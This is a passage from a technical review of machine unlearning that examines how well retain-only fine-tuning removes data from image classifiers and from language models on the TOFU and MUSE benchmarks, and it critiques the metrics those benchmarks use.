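Researchers have tested the baseline most often on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain for comparison. Most of the detailed results date from 2024 and come from small photographs and small networks. They are old for this field, but experiments from 2026 are consistent with them. How much the baseline forgets depends mainly on what is in the forget set and how strongly fine-tuning changes the weights.

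### Removing a whole class

In class-wise forgetting, the forget set is every training image of one class. Ding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 182 epochs, then fine-tuned it on all classes but one for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. A network retrained without the forgotten class misclassified all of that class's images. The fine-tuned network misclassified 8.36% of them on average over five runs, close to Golatkar and colleagues' earlier result on the same task. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned network misclassified about 12%.

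The paper's opening summary table has two column labels swapped. It lists the baseline's accuracy on the retain set as 40.76% and its membership-inference score as 99.92%. The fuller results later in the paper reverse these two numbers, and only that order makes sense, because a network that misclassified most of its retained images could not reach 94.41% accuracy on the test set.

The membership-inference score is the share of forgotten images that the attack classifies as unseen in training. It was 100% for the retrained network and 40.76% for the baseline. So fine-tuning had made the network less confident about many images of the removed class, although it still labeled most of them correctly.

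The arithmetic of the final layer helps to explain this. For each class c, the network computes a score, which includes a constant b_c (the bias), and turns the scores into probabilities. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss with respect to b_c is

p_c − 1 for an image of class c, and p_c for any other image,

where p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c. In the original training, the two kinds of image balance each other. Once class c is gone from the data, every gradient on b_c is positive and every step lowers it. This is the interference that the baseline relies on, but it is weak in a well-trained network. Suppose p_c averages 0.0001 on the retained images. Ten epochs over 45,000 images in batches of 128 make about 3,500 steps, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the bias falls by 3,500 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0035. The momentum setting common in image training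 would make that about 0.035. An image that the network assigns to class c with 99.99% confidence has a lead of about 9.2 to lose. The same push also acts on the weights below the final layer, so the full effect is larger, but it fades as p_c shrinks.

### Removing random images

When the forget set is a random sample from all the classes, fine-tuning on the retained data no longer pushes the network away from a single class. The target error on the forget set also changes, because the retrained network still has thousands of examples of every class and classifies a forgotten photograph about as well as any other new one. On CIFAR-10 it gets between 5% and 6% of the forget set wrong, which is roughly its error on test images. Matching that figure shows only that a network generalises to the deleted images as well as a retrained one would.

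*Challenging Forgets* removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, about 500 photographs. The baseline then misclassified 8.93% of them, compared with 5.85% for the retrained network. The fine-tuned network had become worse at classifying photographs in general, which made it appear to have forgotten more than it needed to. Its test accuracy was 88.53%, against 93.17% for the retrained network, and it misclassified 5.48% of the retained images it had just been trained on.

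A simple calculation separates the two effects. A network that has lost all trace of the forgotten images should do as badly on them as on test images, and a network that remembers them fully should do as well as on its retained images. So a rough measure of forgetting is

(forget error − retain error) / (test error − retain error),

which is 0% when the network treats the forgotten images like retained ones and 100% when it treats them like unseen ones. The table applies this to the random-forgetting results of Ding and colleagues, who used a fixed learning rate of 0.01, and to those of *Challenging Forgets*, which searched for the best rate between 0.0001 and 0.1. Both fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for 10 epochs. All errors are percentages.

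| Data and learning rate | Baseline: forget error | Baseline: retain error | Baseline: test error | Share forgotten | Retrained: forget / test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed rate | 0.18 | 0.08 | 5.75 | 2% | 5.80 / 5.70 |
| CIFAR-10, searched rate, 10% removed | 5.08 | 2.54 | 8.98 | 39% | 5.28 / 5.62 |
| CIFAR-10, searched rate, 1% removed | 8.93 | 5.48 | 11.47 | 58% | 5.85 / 6.83 |
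| CIFAR-100, fixed rate | 0.11 | 0.03 | 24.55 | 0% | 24.75 / 25.43 |
| CIFAR-100, searched rate, 10% removed | 23.10 | 9.56 | 35.58 | 52% | 25.06 / 25.46 |
| Tiny ImageNet, searched rate, 10% removed | 14.41 | 1.28 | 37.99 | 36% | 36.40 / 36.33 |

With 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, the baseline's forget error is within 0.2 points of the retrained network's, but only because two effects happen to cancel. The baseline network has forgotten too little, which lowers its forget error, and has become less accurate overall, which raises it. Its test error is 8.98%, so it would misclassify about 9% of the removed images if it had forgotten them, but it misclassifies only 5.08%.

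### How the training recipe changes the result

On CIFAR-100, the same baseline scores 0.11% in Ding and colleagues' experiment and 23.10% in *Challenging Forgets*, while the retrained networks score about 25%. The architecture and the number of epochs are the same, so the most likely cause is a higher learning rate in *Challenging Forgets*. That rate also lowered test accuracy to 64.42%, ten points below the retrained network. Ding and colleagues' run forgot almost nothing but kept test accuracy at 75.45%, slightly above retraining. Both experiments used ten epochs, so they don't show the effect of training for longer.

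The trade-off between forgetting and accuracy was better on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where the baseline went about a third of the way to full forgetting and lost only 1.7 points of test accuracy. The share of full forgetting reached on the 1% forget set is the least certain, because that set is small and the baseline's forget error had a standard deviation of 2.74 points across trials.

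Developers also need a reference to find the best learning rate. The natural reference is the retrained network, but a developer who had one would not need unlearning. Without it, the developer has to choose between a low rate, at which the network forgets nothing, and a high rate, at which the damage to the network is visible but the forgetting is hard to measure.

*Challenging Forgets* also tested CF-k with k = 1, which fine-tunes only the final layer. On a random 10% of CIFAR-10, this network misclassified 0.02% of the images it was meant to forget and kept a test accuracy of 94.45%. When Goel and colleagues used the same method to remove a whole class, the network stopped recognising most images of that class. The final layer can suppress a label that the retained data never uses, through the gradient on b_c. It has no similar way to forget 5,000 randomly chosen images whose labels all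 remain in use, so anything the baseline forgets about them must come from changes in the earlier layers.

Summary scores tend to hide these differences. Both papers average the gaps to the retrained network over four measures: forget error, membership inference, retain accuracy and test accuracy. Ding and colleagues' baseline has an average gap of 4.48 points for random forgetting on CIFAR-10 and 37.84 for class removal. The first figure is only slightly better than the 4.93 that an untouched network would have if it classified every forgotten image correctly, had a membership score of zero and otherwise matched retraining.

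The membership measure is also weak. On randomly removed CIFAR-10 images, the attack labelled only 13.91% as unseen by the retrained network, although that network had trained on none of them. It labelled the rest as training images because a good classifier assigns high confidence to most ordinary photographs. The baseline's score of 1.70% is still far below the retrained network's.

### Forget sets chosen to be hard

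Random forget sets vary from draw to draw, so *Challenging Forgets* looked for the set of images that is hardest to unlearn. Its method trains a network to classify the retained images correctly and the currently selected images wrongly, then shifts the selection towards images that this network still gets right, and repeats. After about 20 rounds, the selected images are ones that a network classifies correctly even after being trained to get them wrong.

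Like the ResNet-50 described earlier, a ResNet-18 retrained without such a set had a forget error of 0.00%, whether the set contained 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The baseline's forget error was at most 0.14%. These images are redundant, because a network can learn to classify them from the remaining ones. On CIFAR-100, a network trained without the hardest 5% or 10% had higher test accuracy than one trained on the full data. When *Challenging Forgets* applied the search to photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, the search selected many blonde women. Blonde hair and being female are correlated in that collection, so a network trained on the other photographs can easily predict these women's hair colour.

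The hard forget sets also show that aggressive fine-tuning does not selectively reduce accuracy on the forget set. When the forget set was the hardest 1% of images, the fine-tuned network misclassified 9.31% of the retained images and 0.13% of the forget set.

Judged by similarity to the retrained network, these sets are easy, and the methods that change the network least score best. On the hardest 10%, fine-tuning only the final layer had an average gap of 0.08 points, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, which almost entirely reflected lost accuracy elsewhere. SalUn, which trains selected weights on randomly relabelled forget images, had a gap of 24.51. Its network still labelled 99% of the forgotten images correctly, but the attack classified 96.43% of them as unseen, compared with 0.00% for the retrained network. SalUn had made the deleted images look unusual, though they would look ordinary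 to a network that had never trained on them.

Even a retrained network can recognise these images, so *Challenging Forgets* ends with the question of whether retraining is the right definition of exact unlearning.

### Memorisation and entanglement

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, chose forget sets by measurable properties of the images instead of by search. One property is memorisation. The memorisation score of a training image is the difference between two probabilities:

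P(correct label | trained with the image) − P(correct label | trained without it).

A typical photograph of a cat scores near 0, because the network classifies it correctly whether or not it was trained on it. A mislabelled or very odd photograph scores near 1, because the network predicts the given label only if it was trained on that photograph. Most training images have low scores, which is why retraining without a random sample changes so little.

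Zhao and colleagues also devised a score, "tug-of-war" (ToW), that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards likeness to the retrained network:

ToW = (1 − Δ_forget)(1 − Δ_retain)(1 − Δ_test),

where each Δ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained network on that set of images. Applied to the CIFAR-10 results above, the formula gives about 0.08 for the baseline on class removal. For random forgetting, it gives 0.943 for Ding and colleagues' gentle run and 0.940 for the aggressive run with 10% removed. The first network had forgotten almost nothing, while the second had forgotten partly and lost accuracy, and an untouched network would score about 0.942. On random forget sets, then, a high score of this kind says little about forgetting.

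To make the test more informative, Zhao and colleagues built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high memorisation. Without any unlearning, the original network scored well on the low set but very badly on the high set, because a network retrained without the high set fails on most of its images. Of the compared methods, fine-tuning did best on the medium set from CIFAR-10, and SalUn did best on the high set. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning disturbs the weights in no particular direction, so the network first starts to misclassify images it has only half learned. A retrained network often misclassifies those images too. Highly memorised images would need a stronger disturbance than the usual fine-tuning recipe supplies.

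The baseline may be useful as one part of a larger procedure. On a CIFAR-10 forget set made of 1,000 images from each memorisation level (low, medium and high), fine-tuning scored 0.849, above SalUn (0.731) and NegGrad+ (0.802), which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a retain loss. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned in three stages, unlearning the least memorised images first, the score rose to 0.937. Splitting the same images at random into three stages lowered it to 0.712, so the improvement came from the grouping. Leaving the low group alone, fine-tuning for the medium group and using SalUn for the high group gave the best score, 0.965. Fine-tuning in stages takes a lot of compute, though, since each stage needs at least one pass over the retain set. Plain fine-tuning's advantage over other methods did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.734 and NegGrad+ scored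 0.861.

The other property is entanglement, which describes how thoroughly the forgotten and retained images mix in the network's internal features. Zhao and colleagues measure it as

ES = (V_R + V_F) / ½[(μ_R − μ)² + (μ_F − μ)²].

V_R and V_F are the spreads of the features within the retain set and the forget set, μ_R and μ_F are the average features of each set, and μ is the average over all the training images. The score is high when each set is widely spread and the two averages nearly coincide. On CIFAR-10, their three forget sets had scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. All the methods, including fine-tuning, matched retraining less well as the score rose. Relabelling methods declined most, probably because teaching the network a wrong label for one image also changes its answer for retained images with similar features.

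The baseline can forget poorly even when entanglement is low. A trained network groups the images of a class together and away from the others, so a whole class should have a much lower entanglement score than any of the sets Zhao and colleagues tested. Yet the baseline is furthest from retraining when a class is removed. This agrees with the linear theory, whose predicted gap is largest when the forget and retain sets share no features. Zhao and colleagues formed their sets by sorting images by distance from the overall average, so their results cover degrees of mixing among images whose classes stay in the retain set.

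### Adding a sparsity penalty

ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the close relative of the baseline that also penalises large weights, uses a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Unlike ordinary weight decay, whose pull weakens as a weight shrinks, this penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force and can bring small ones all the way there. *Challenging Forgets* searched penalties between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ and learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1. At the top of both ranges, each step moves a weight by 10⁻⁵, which adds up to about 0.035 over 3,500 steps, enough to matter for small weights.

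The penalty's benefit is modest and inconsistent. When the forget set was a random 1% of CIFAR-10, penalised fine-tuning misclassified 5.89% of it, almost exactly the same share as the retrained network, and its test accuracy was two points higher than the plain baseline's. When the forget set was 10%, it forgot slightly less than the baseline and had nearly the same test accuracy. On Zhao and colleagues' mixed forget sets, the penalty lowered the ToW score from 0.849 to 0.794 on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 0.734 to 0.824 on CIFAR-100.

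### Forgetting part of a class

The newest of these experiments use forget sets that resemble part of the retained data. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories of five classes each, then tried to make it forget one class, aquarium fish, while retaining the other four kinds of fish. They ran similar tests with vision transformers. One had to forget dogs but retain other mammals in Tiny ImageNet, and another, which classified photos of celebrities by sex and whether they were smiling, had to forget a group defined by age and eyeglasses.

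The baseline fine-tunes the model on the retained images, for 10 epochs in the fish and dog tasks. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten group before and after fine-tuning, for both the training images in the forget set and test images of the same kind.

| Forgotten group | Before: training images | Before: test images | After: training images | After: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish | 99.99% | 90.00% | 76.67% | 62.33% |
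| Dogs | 99.53% | 89.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| Celebrities | 98.91% | 81.37% | 69.23% | 67.56% |

Cheng and colleagues want the model to fail on the forgotten group, so they judge methods by absolute loss, and the baseline does badly by that standard in all three tasks. Their own method misclassified every training image of an aquarium fish and kept 98.17% accuracy on the other fish. However, their main comparisons do not include a retrained network. Such a network could probably classify some aquarium fish correctly after learning from the other four kinds, so 0% accuracy is probably lower than retraining would produce.

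Even without a retrained network for comparison, the difference in accuracy between training and test images gives some evidence of forgetting, because a network that had never trained on the forgotten photographs would do about equally well on both. For aquarium fish, the difference was 10 points before fine-tuning and 14 points after it, so the deleted photographs still influenced the network. This result is very uncertain, since accuracy on the training images varied by almost 8 points between three runs. The difference shrank from 10 points to about 2 for dogs, and from 18 to about 2 for celebrities. In those tasks, fine-tuning seems to have removed much of the network's advantage on the individual photographs, but the network largely kept its ability to recognise the group, with 88.33% accuracy on unseen dogs.

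In both tasks, that partial success came with lower accuracy on the other categories. In the dog task, test accuracy on the other nine categories fell by about four points. In the celebrity task, accuracy on the retained training photographs of the other sex-and-smile categories fell from 99.53% to 91.57%, so the network lost much of what it had memorised about people it was supposed to remember.

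The sparsity penalty gave mixed results here too. It cut accuracy on the aquarium-fish training images to 55.93%, while test accuracy on the other fish was 82.42%, but in the celebrity task the penalised version forgot less than the plain baseline. Cheng and colleagues also used a different optimiser for the penalised version on CIFAR-100, so the penalty may not account for all of the difference there.

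Their one experiment with text produced a larger drop than any of the image tasks. They trained a classifier to separate toxic sentences from normal ones, after deliberately labelling every sentence about LGBTQ people as normal. The forget set was the toxic sentences with that wrong label. Fine-tuning on the rest of the data cut the share of these sentences classified as normal from 85.06% to 50.04%. Here the retained data contradicts the forget set, because it contains correctly labelled toxic sentences about other groups, but the classifier still classified half of the mislabelled sentences as normal.

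## TOFU: forgetting fictitious authors

Retraining without the forget set is practical for a small image classifier, but repeating the pretraining of a large language model takes far too much compute. In TOFU, Maini and colleagues avoid this problem by using fine-tuning to teach a pretrained model about 200 fictitious authors. Producing a reference model then takes only another round of fine-tuning, without the forget set. But the benchmark covers only facts that a model learned in a short run after pretraining.

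### The invented authors

GPT-4 generated the fictitious authors, along with 20 questions and detailed answers about each, from prompts that specified the author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations. An earlier trial with 50 authors had used a prompt without these details, and the authors were too similar. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, most had a university education, and words such as "tides" and "shadows" recurred in their book titles. Specifying the details and taking title keywords from a large list of real books produced more variety. Variety matters for unlearning because a model can guess facts about a forgotten author from retained authors who are very similar.

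The dataset contains 4,000 question-answer pairs. During fine-tuning, the question serves as the prompt, and the loss covers only the answer. After five epochs, the model has learned the answers almost word for word. On a sample of the questions, the ROUGE-L score rose from 0.364 to 0.985 for Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and from 0.440 to 0.869 for the smaller Phi-1.5.

The three tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data (40, 200 or 400 questions). Each task has its own retrained model, which Maini and colleagues call the "retain model". They test every model on the forget set and the retain set, and also on questions about real authors and world facts to see how far any damage spreads.

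### Truth ratio, model utility and forget quality

ROUGE-L only compares words, so a model could avoid the exact wording of an answer and still know the fact. The truth ratio is meant to catch this. It compares how likely the model finds some wrong answers with how likely it finds a paraphrase of the right one:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length).

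The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not penalized for their length. The ratio uses a paraphrase of the right answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. For each question, GPT-4 wrote the paraphrase and five wrong answers with a similar form. For a question about the genre of an invented author called Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrase gives historical fiction and one of the wrong answers gives romance. If the model assigns 0.6 per token to the paraphrase and 0.3 on average to the wrong answers, the truth ratio is 0.5. A model that assigns them similar probabilities has a ratio near 1. The published formula takes an ordinary average of the wrong answers' probabilities, while the released code takes a geometric mean, so the two values can differ slightly.

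Model utility measures how well the model still works outside the forget set. It combines three measures (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE-L, and the truth ratio rescaled so that higher is better) on three sets of questions (retained authors, real authors and world facts). The score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one low number reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If eight of them were 0.9 and one were 0.1, the ordinary average would be 0.81 but the harmonic mean would be 0.48.

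Forget quality compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. Each model has a truth ratio for every question in the forget set, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far apart the two collections of ratios are. Suppose the forget set had only five questions, with these ratios:

- unlearned model: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9
- retrained model: 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1

For any value x, one can count the share of each model's ratios that are no higher than x.

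| x | Share for the unlearned model | Share for the retrained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The test statistic D is the largest difference at any x, here 0.8. With n questions for each model, the formula in Maini and colleagues' appendix works out to

p = 2e^(−nD²),

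with a ceiling of 1. For five questions and D = 0.8, p is about 0.08, so even a difference this large could plausibly be chance. With 40 questions and the same D, p would be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

To check the measure, Maini and colleagues compared retrained models from the three tasks with one another on questions that none of them had seen. The p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99, so the test found no significant difference between models that should be alike.

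### The four methods in the original paper

The paper tests four unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set.
- Gradient difference does the same and adds a retain loss.
- KL minimisation also raises the loss on the forget set, but it protects the rest of the model by penalising any change from the original model's predictions on retained questions.
- Preference optimisation trains the model to answer forgotten questions with one of 100 variants of "I don't know", next to a retain loss.

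Retain-only fine-tuning is not among them.

All four methods did badly. On the 1% forget set, no version of Llama-2-7B reached a forget quality above 0.01, and training Phi-1.5 for ten epochs instead of five did not bring it above the 0.05 threshold. On the larger forget sets, some models reached good forget quality, but only after their utility had collapsed. Some produced gibberish after two epochs. Under gradient difference on the 5% set, ROUGE-L fell sharply for the retained authors, less for real authors and hardly at all for world facts, so the damage was worst on material close to what was forgotten.

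Three of these methods use retained data, but only combined with a forgetting term, so the experiments provide only one hint about the baseline. Maini and colleagues tried several learning rates and found that 10⁻⁶ was too small to change the weights appreciably, so they chose 10⁻⁵. Retain-only fine-tuning has no forgetting term to enlarge its gradients, so at a rate near the bottom of the range they tried, it should leave the model nearly unchanged.

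### What the baseline does

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, ran the baseline on the task of forgetting 10% of the authors. They used Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and trained small adapters (LoRA) instead of the full weights. They first trained the models on all 200 authors for five epochs. For the baseline, they then trained on the 180 retained authors for one more epoch (225 steps), with the same learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and batch size of 16. They averaged the results over three runs.

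| Model | Forget set, ROUGE-L | Retain set, ROUGE-L | Test set, ROUGE-L | Forget set, truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 0.908 | 0.901 | 0.812 | 0.508 |
| Llama-2-7B, baseline | 0.772 | 0.887 | 0.775 | 0.510 |
| Llama-2-7B, retrained | 0.381 | 0.917 | 0.818 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.848 | 0.808 | 0.664 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B, baseline | 0.727 | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.390 |
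| Qwen3-8B, retrained | 0.375 | 0.827 | 0.687 | 0.537 |

By ROUGE-L, the baseline moves both Llama and Qwen about 26% of the way from the original model to the retrained one. The gradient argument implied almost no effect on TOFU, but it applies to small steps, and Lu and colleagues' learning rate is 15 times the one in the original TOFU experiments. (The two rates are not strictly comparable, because one applies to adapters and the other to full weights.) A higher rate disturbs memorised answers more, even when retained and forgotten data do not conflict. Weight decay is far too weak over 225 steps to explain the drop.

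The drop was also fairly selective, as Llama's score fell by 0.136 on the forgotten authors and by only 0.014 on the retained ones. Lu and colleagues ran the same baseline on a second dataset of 8,000 scientific paper abstracts, where the task was to forget 400 abstracts from one field. Llama's ROUGE-L fell by 0.179 on the forgotten abstracts but also by 0.132 on the retained ones, which the baseline had just trained on. For Qwen, the falls were 0.285 and 0.253. Most of the apparent forgetting on this second dataset was general damage to memorised text, as in the aggressive runs on image classifiers.

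Even the selective drop on TOFU may not be a loss of facts. The truth ratio on the forget set rose by 0.002 for Llama and 0.012 for Qwen, where full forgetting would have raised it by 0.161 and 0.159 respectively. By this measure, the baseline produced 1% and 8% of the change expected from full forgetting, compared with 26% by ROUGE-L. The truth ratio uses a paraphrase, so it depends less on whether the model can still recite the sentence from its training data. The simplest reading is that the extra epoch weakened the model's recall of the exact wording and left its preference for the true facts nearly intact.

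Another measure gives a similar result. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which part of the training data a response came from. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score for the forget set was 0.738 for the original Llama model and 0.732 after fine-tuning on retained data only. Their own unlearning method, DareU, lowered the score to 0.324, but the comparison favours DareU because its reinforcement learning directly rewards a low score from such a classifier.

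The membership-inference test does not settle the matter, because it separated the forget set from unseen questions almost perfectly even for the retrained model (0.9971), which had never trained on the forget set. The original model scored 1.0000 and the baseline 0.9998. The test is probably detecting a difference in kind between the forgotten and unseen questions rather than membership.

The baseline compares fairly well with dedicated methods, mainly because it doesn't damage the model. Lu and colleagues take the tug-of-war score from Zhao and colleagues' work on images and compute it from differences in ROUGE-L. On Llama, the baseline scored 0.563, above gradient ascent (0.009), negative preference optimization (0.239) and training the model to answer "I don't know" (0.548). Gradient difference scored 0.614 and DareU 0.816. The baseline produced no gibberish on the forgotten questions,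 whereas gradient ascent produced it for every one.

A Llama model scores 0.455 before any unlearning, compared with about 0.94 for an image network on random forget sets. The score is more informative on TOFU because there is much more room between doing nothing and succeeding. However, the paper's score of 0.702 for the baseline on Qwen is too high. The tug-of-war score is a product of three factors no larger than 1, and the factor for the forget set is 1 − (0.727 − 0.375) = 0.648, so the score can't be higher than that. The averages in the table give about 0.63.

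On Llama, the baseline took 254 seconds, compared with 1,224 for retraining and 31 for gradient ascent. Retraining is quick on TOFU because it takes only five epochs of fine-tuning, so the baseline saves time only by running one epoch instead of five. The baseline also used 3,600 retained questions, which is more than TOFU's compute rule allows. In Maini and colleagues' set-up, gradient difference uses 2,000 over five epochs. A baseline that kept to the rule would presumably forget even less.

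### When the retained data contains the same facts

In a variation of the Llama experiment, Lu and colleagues added paraphrases of the 400 forgotten samples to the retain set, so the retained data still contained all the forgotten facts. In this extreme case of overlap, the retrained model's ROUGE-L on the forget set rose to 0.559, compared with 0.768 for the original model. This fits the linear theory, in which overlap brings the retrained model closer to the original.

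The baseline scored 0.599, about four fifths of the way to the retrained model. Its tug-of-war score of 0.916 was the best of all the methods tested, well ahead of DareU's 0.797. Judged by similarity to the retrained model, retain-only fine-tuning worked very well here.

The epoch of fine-tuning on paraphrases alone is unlikely to have removed any facts, because the paraphrases contained them. More plausibly, the model had learned two wordings of each answer, and this epoch moved it towards the second. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the first wording, so the score fell. This result might be acceptable to someone who wanted a particular document to stop influencing the model's phrasing, but it would not help someone who wanted the information removed.

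### Why zero is the wrong target

Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 on TOFU questions before it was trained on any of the authors, and Lu and colleagues' retrained model scored 0.381 on questions about the forgotten authors. Neither model had been trained on the answers to those questions, but both scored this high because TOFU's answers repeat much of the question.

The father of Edward Patrick Sullivan, one of the forgotten authors, is a radiologist, and one question asks which of Sullivan's books shows this influence most. The reference answer names *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle* and adds that one of its characters is a physician. The retrained model made up a title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, in a sentence that otherwise followed the question. Its answer is wrong, but it contains 14 of the reference answer's 38 words in the same order (counting a possessive as one word). This gives a ROUGE-L score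 of 0.37, close to the retrained model's average over the whole forget set.

A method that scores much lower than the retrained model has therefore not forgotten better. Gradient ascent lowered Llama's score on the forget set to 0.000, but it also lowered the score on the retained authors to 0.001. Training the model to say "I don't know" gave 0.028 on the forget set and kept most of the retained knowledge, but this behavior differs from that of the retrained model, which guesses instead of refusing.

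The floor also depends on how the questions are worded. When Lu and colleagues reworded the forgotten questions, Llama's scores were 0.522 for the original model, 0.466 for the baseline and 0.348 for the retrained model. The gap between the original and retrained models shrank from 0.527 to 0.174, so about two thirds of it had depended on using the training wording. The baseline closed 32% of the remaining gap, or 0.056 points. Someone who took 0.908 as the starting score and zero as the target could mistake the original model's 0.522 for substantial forgetting, although nothing had been done to the model.

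Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, try not to count words repeated from the question as leakage. On the 10% task with Llama-3.1-8B, they use GPT-4o to judge whether each response contains target information that nobody could infer from the question alone, and the leakage rate is the share of responses that do. By this measure, the made-up title about Sullivan would not count as a leak, whatever its ROUGE-L score.

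The correct target for leakage is still above zero, because a model can guess right. One of the forgotten facts in their examples is that the father of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer. The question does not reveal this, so a judge should mark "civil engineer" as a leak, but it is a common occupation, and a model that had never heard of the author could well guess it. Other answers are easier to guess, such as an author's genre or language. The target should therefore be the retrained model's leakage rate on the same questions, since a method with zero leakage would be avoiding answers that a model without the knowledge sometimes gets right. Kim and colleagues plot every method's leakage relative to the original model's, which they set at 100%, and a reader needs the retrained model's rate on that scale to know when a method has done enough.

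Their experiments also show that measured leakage depends heavily on how the questions are worded. They wrote indirect versions of the TOFU questions, which describe an author instead of naming her (for instance, as a Taiwanese writer of books on leadership). RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the target material, looked fairly effective on direct questions, but on indirect ones it cut leakage by only 6.7% relative to the original model. They did not test retain-only fine-tuning. The closest equivalent for that baseline is the set of reworded questions from Lu and colleagues, which is an easier test because the questions still name the author.

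### Can forget quality register a little forgetting?

Lu and colleagues do not report forget quality, so the baseline's score has to be inferred from how the test behaves. Maini and colleagues report p-values comparing the original Llama-2-7B model with the retrained one. The formula above converts these to values of D and also gives the largest D that still yields p = 0.05, the usual threshold for success.

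| Forgotten | Questions | Original model: p | Original model: D | D at p = 0.05 | Pretrained model: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | about 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.165 |
| 5% | 200 | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 400 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | about 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

In the 10% task, a method that removed a quarter of the difference would bring D down to 0.25. The p-value would rise from 10⁻¹⁹ to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, but both would appear as 0.00 in a table with two decimals. To pass the threshold, a method has to remove about 70% of the difference. In the 1% task a third is enough, because 40 questions give the test much less power. Removing a third in the 10% task would give a p-value below 10⁻⁸. Forget quality can therefore show partial forgetting if a paper reports it on a logarithmic scale, but its values aren't directly comparable between forget sets of different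 sizes.

The test also misses some changes because it uses only the largest difference between the two curves. In the example with five questions, raising the unlearned model's lowest truth ratio from 0.2 to 0.45 leaves D at 0.8, so forget quality would not change even though the model would have lost most of its preference for the right answer to that question.

A low p-value also does not show in which direction a model differs from the retrained model. In the 1% task, a model with random weights, which knows nothing, has the same forget quality (5.0 × 10⁻⁴) as the original model, which knows every forgotten author. The pretrained model, in the last column of the table, has never seen any TOFU data, yet its forget quality falls below 0.05 in two of the three tasks. Maini and colleagues count these as cases where the test cannot distinguish the models, which is hard to reconcile with a p-value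 of 0.003. The difference probably arises because the retrained model has learned the style of TOFU's answers from the retained authors and the pretrained model has not. A model can therefore fail the test even if it knows nothing about the forgotten authors.

For retain-only fine-tuning, the most important detail is that forget quality is computed from the truth ratio, not ROUGE-L. The baseline's clearest effect on TOFU is a fall in ROUGE-L, while its average truth ratio barely changed. Unless shifts in individual truth ratios cancelled out in the average, the baseline's forget quality in the 10% task would be close to the original model's, somewhere near 10⁻¹⁹.

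## MUSE and memorised news and books

TOFU's forget sets consist of short questions and answers, but many removal requests concern long texts, such as a novel or a newspaper archive. The owner may object to the model copying the text, knowing the facts in it, or both. On TOFU, the baseline weakened the model's recall of exact answers but left its preference for the true facts nearly intact, so a method can weaken one kind of memory without much affecting the other. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores the two separately.

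### News articles and Harry Potter

The news corpus consists of BBC articles published after August 2023. Lee and colleagues randomly divided them into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set, which no model trains on. They started from Llama-2-7B, which was released before the articles were published. As on TOFU, they fine-tuned it to produce both the original and the retrained model, here for five epochs, so the knowledge to be unlearned came from a short fine-tuning run.

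The forget set has about 0.8 million tokens in the main experiment and 3.3 million in a test of larger requests. *Unilogit* (2025) counts the same corpus in passages, with 3,554 to forget and 3,555 to retain, and runs unlearning on 889 of the passages to forget, about a quarter. The retained news is split into two halves of 1.6 million tokens. Unlearning methods may train on one half, and the benchmark measures retention on the other.

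The second corpus comes from the Harry Potter series. Its forget set has 1.1 million tokens, which *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes as four of the books. Its holdout set has another 0.6 million tokens from the books. The retain set consists of pages from a Harry Potter fan wiki, with 0.5 million tokens for scoring and 0.2 million for training. The starting model is ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data did not include the books.

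In the news corpus, the forgotten and retained texts are of the same kind but mostly cover different events. In the book corpus, the wiki pages describe the same characters, spells and plots as the forgotten books, in different words. *GROM* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that needs no gradient steps, treats the book corpus as more entangled and gives its retained text a weight of 80, compared with 10 for the news corpus.

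### Passages, facts and traces of membership

MUSE measures verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage it was meant to forget and using ROUGE-L to compare its continuation with the real one. This score is called VerbMem.

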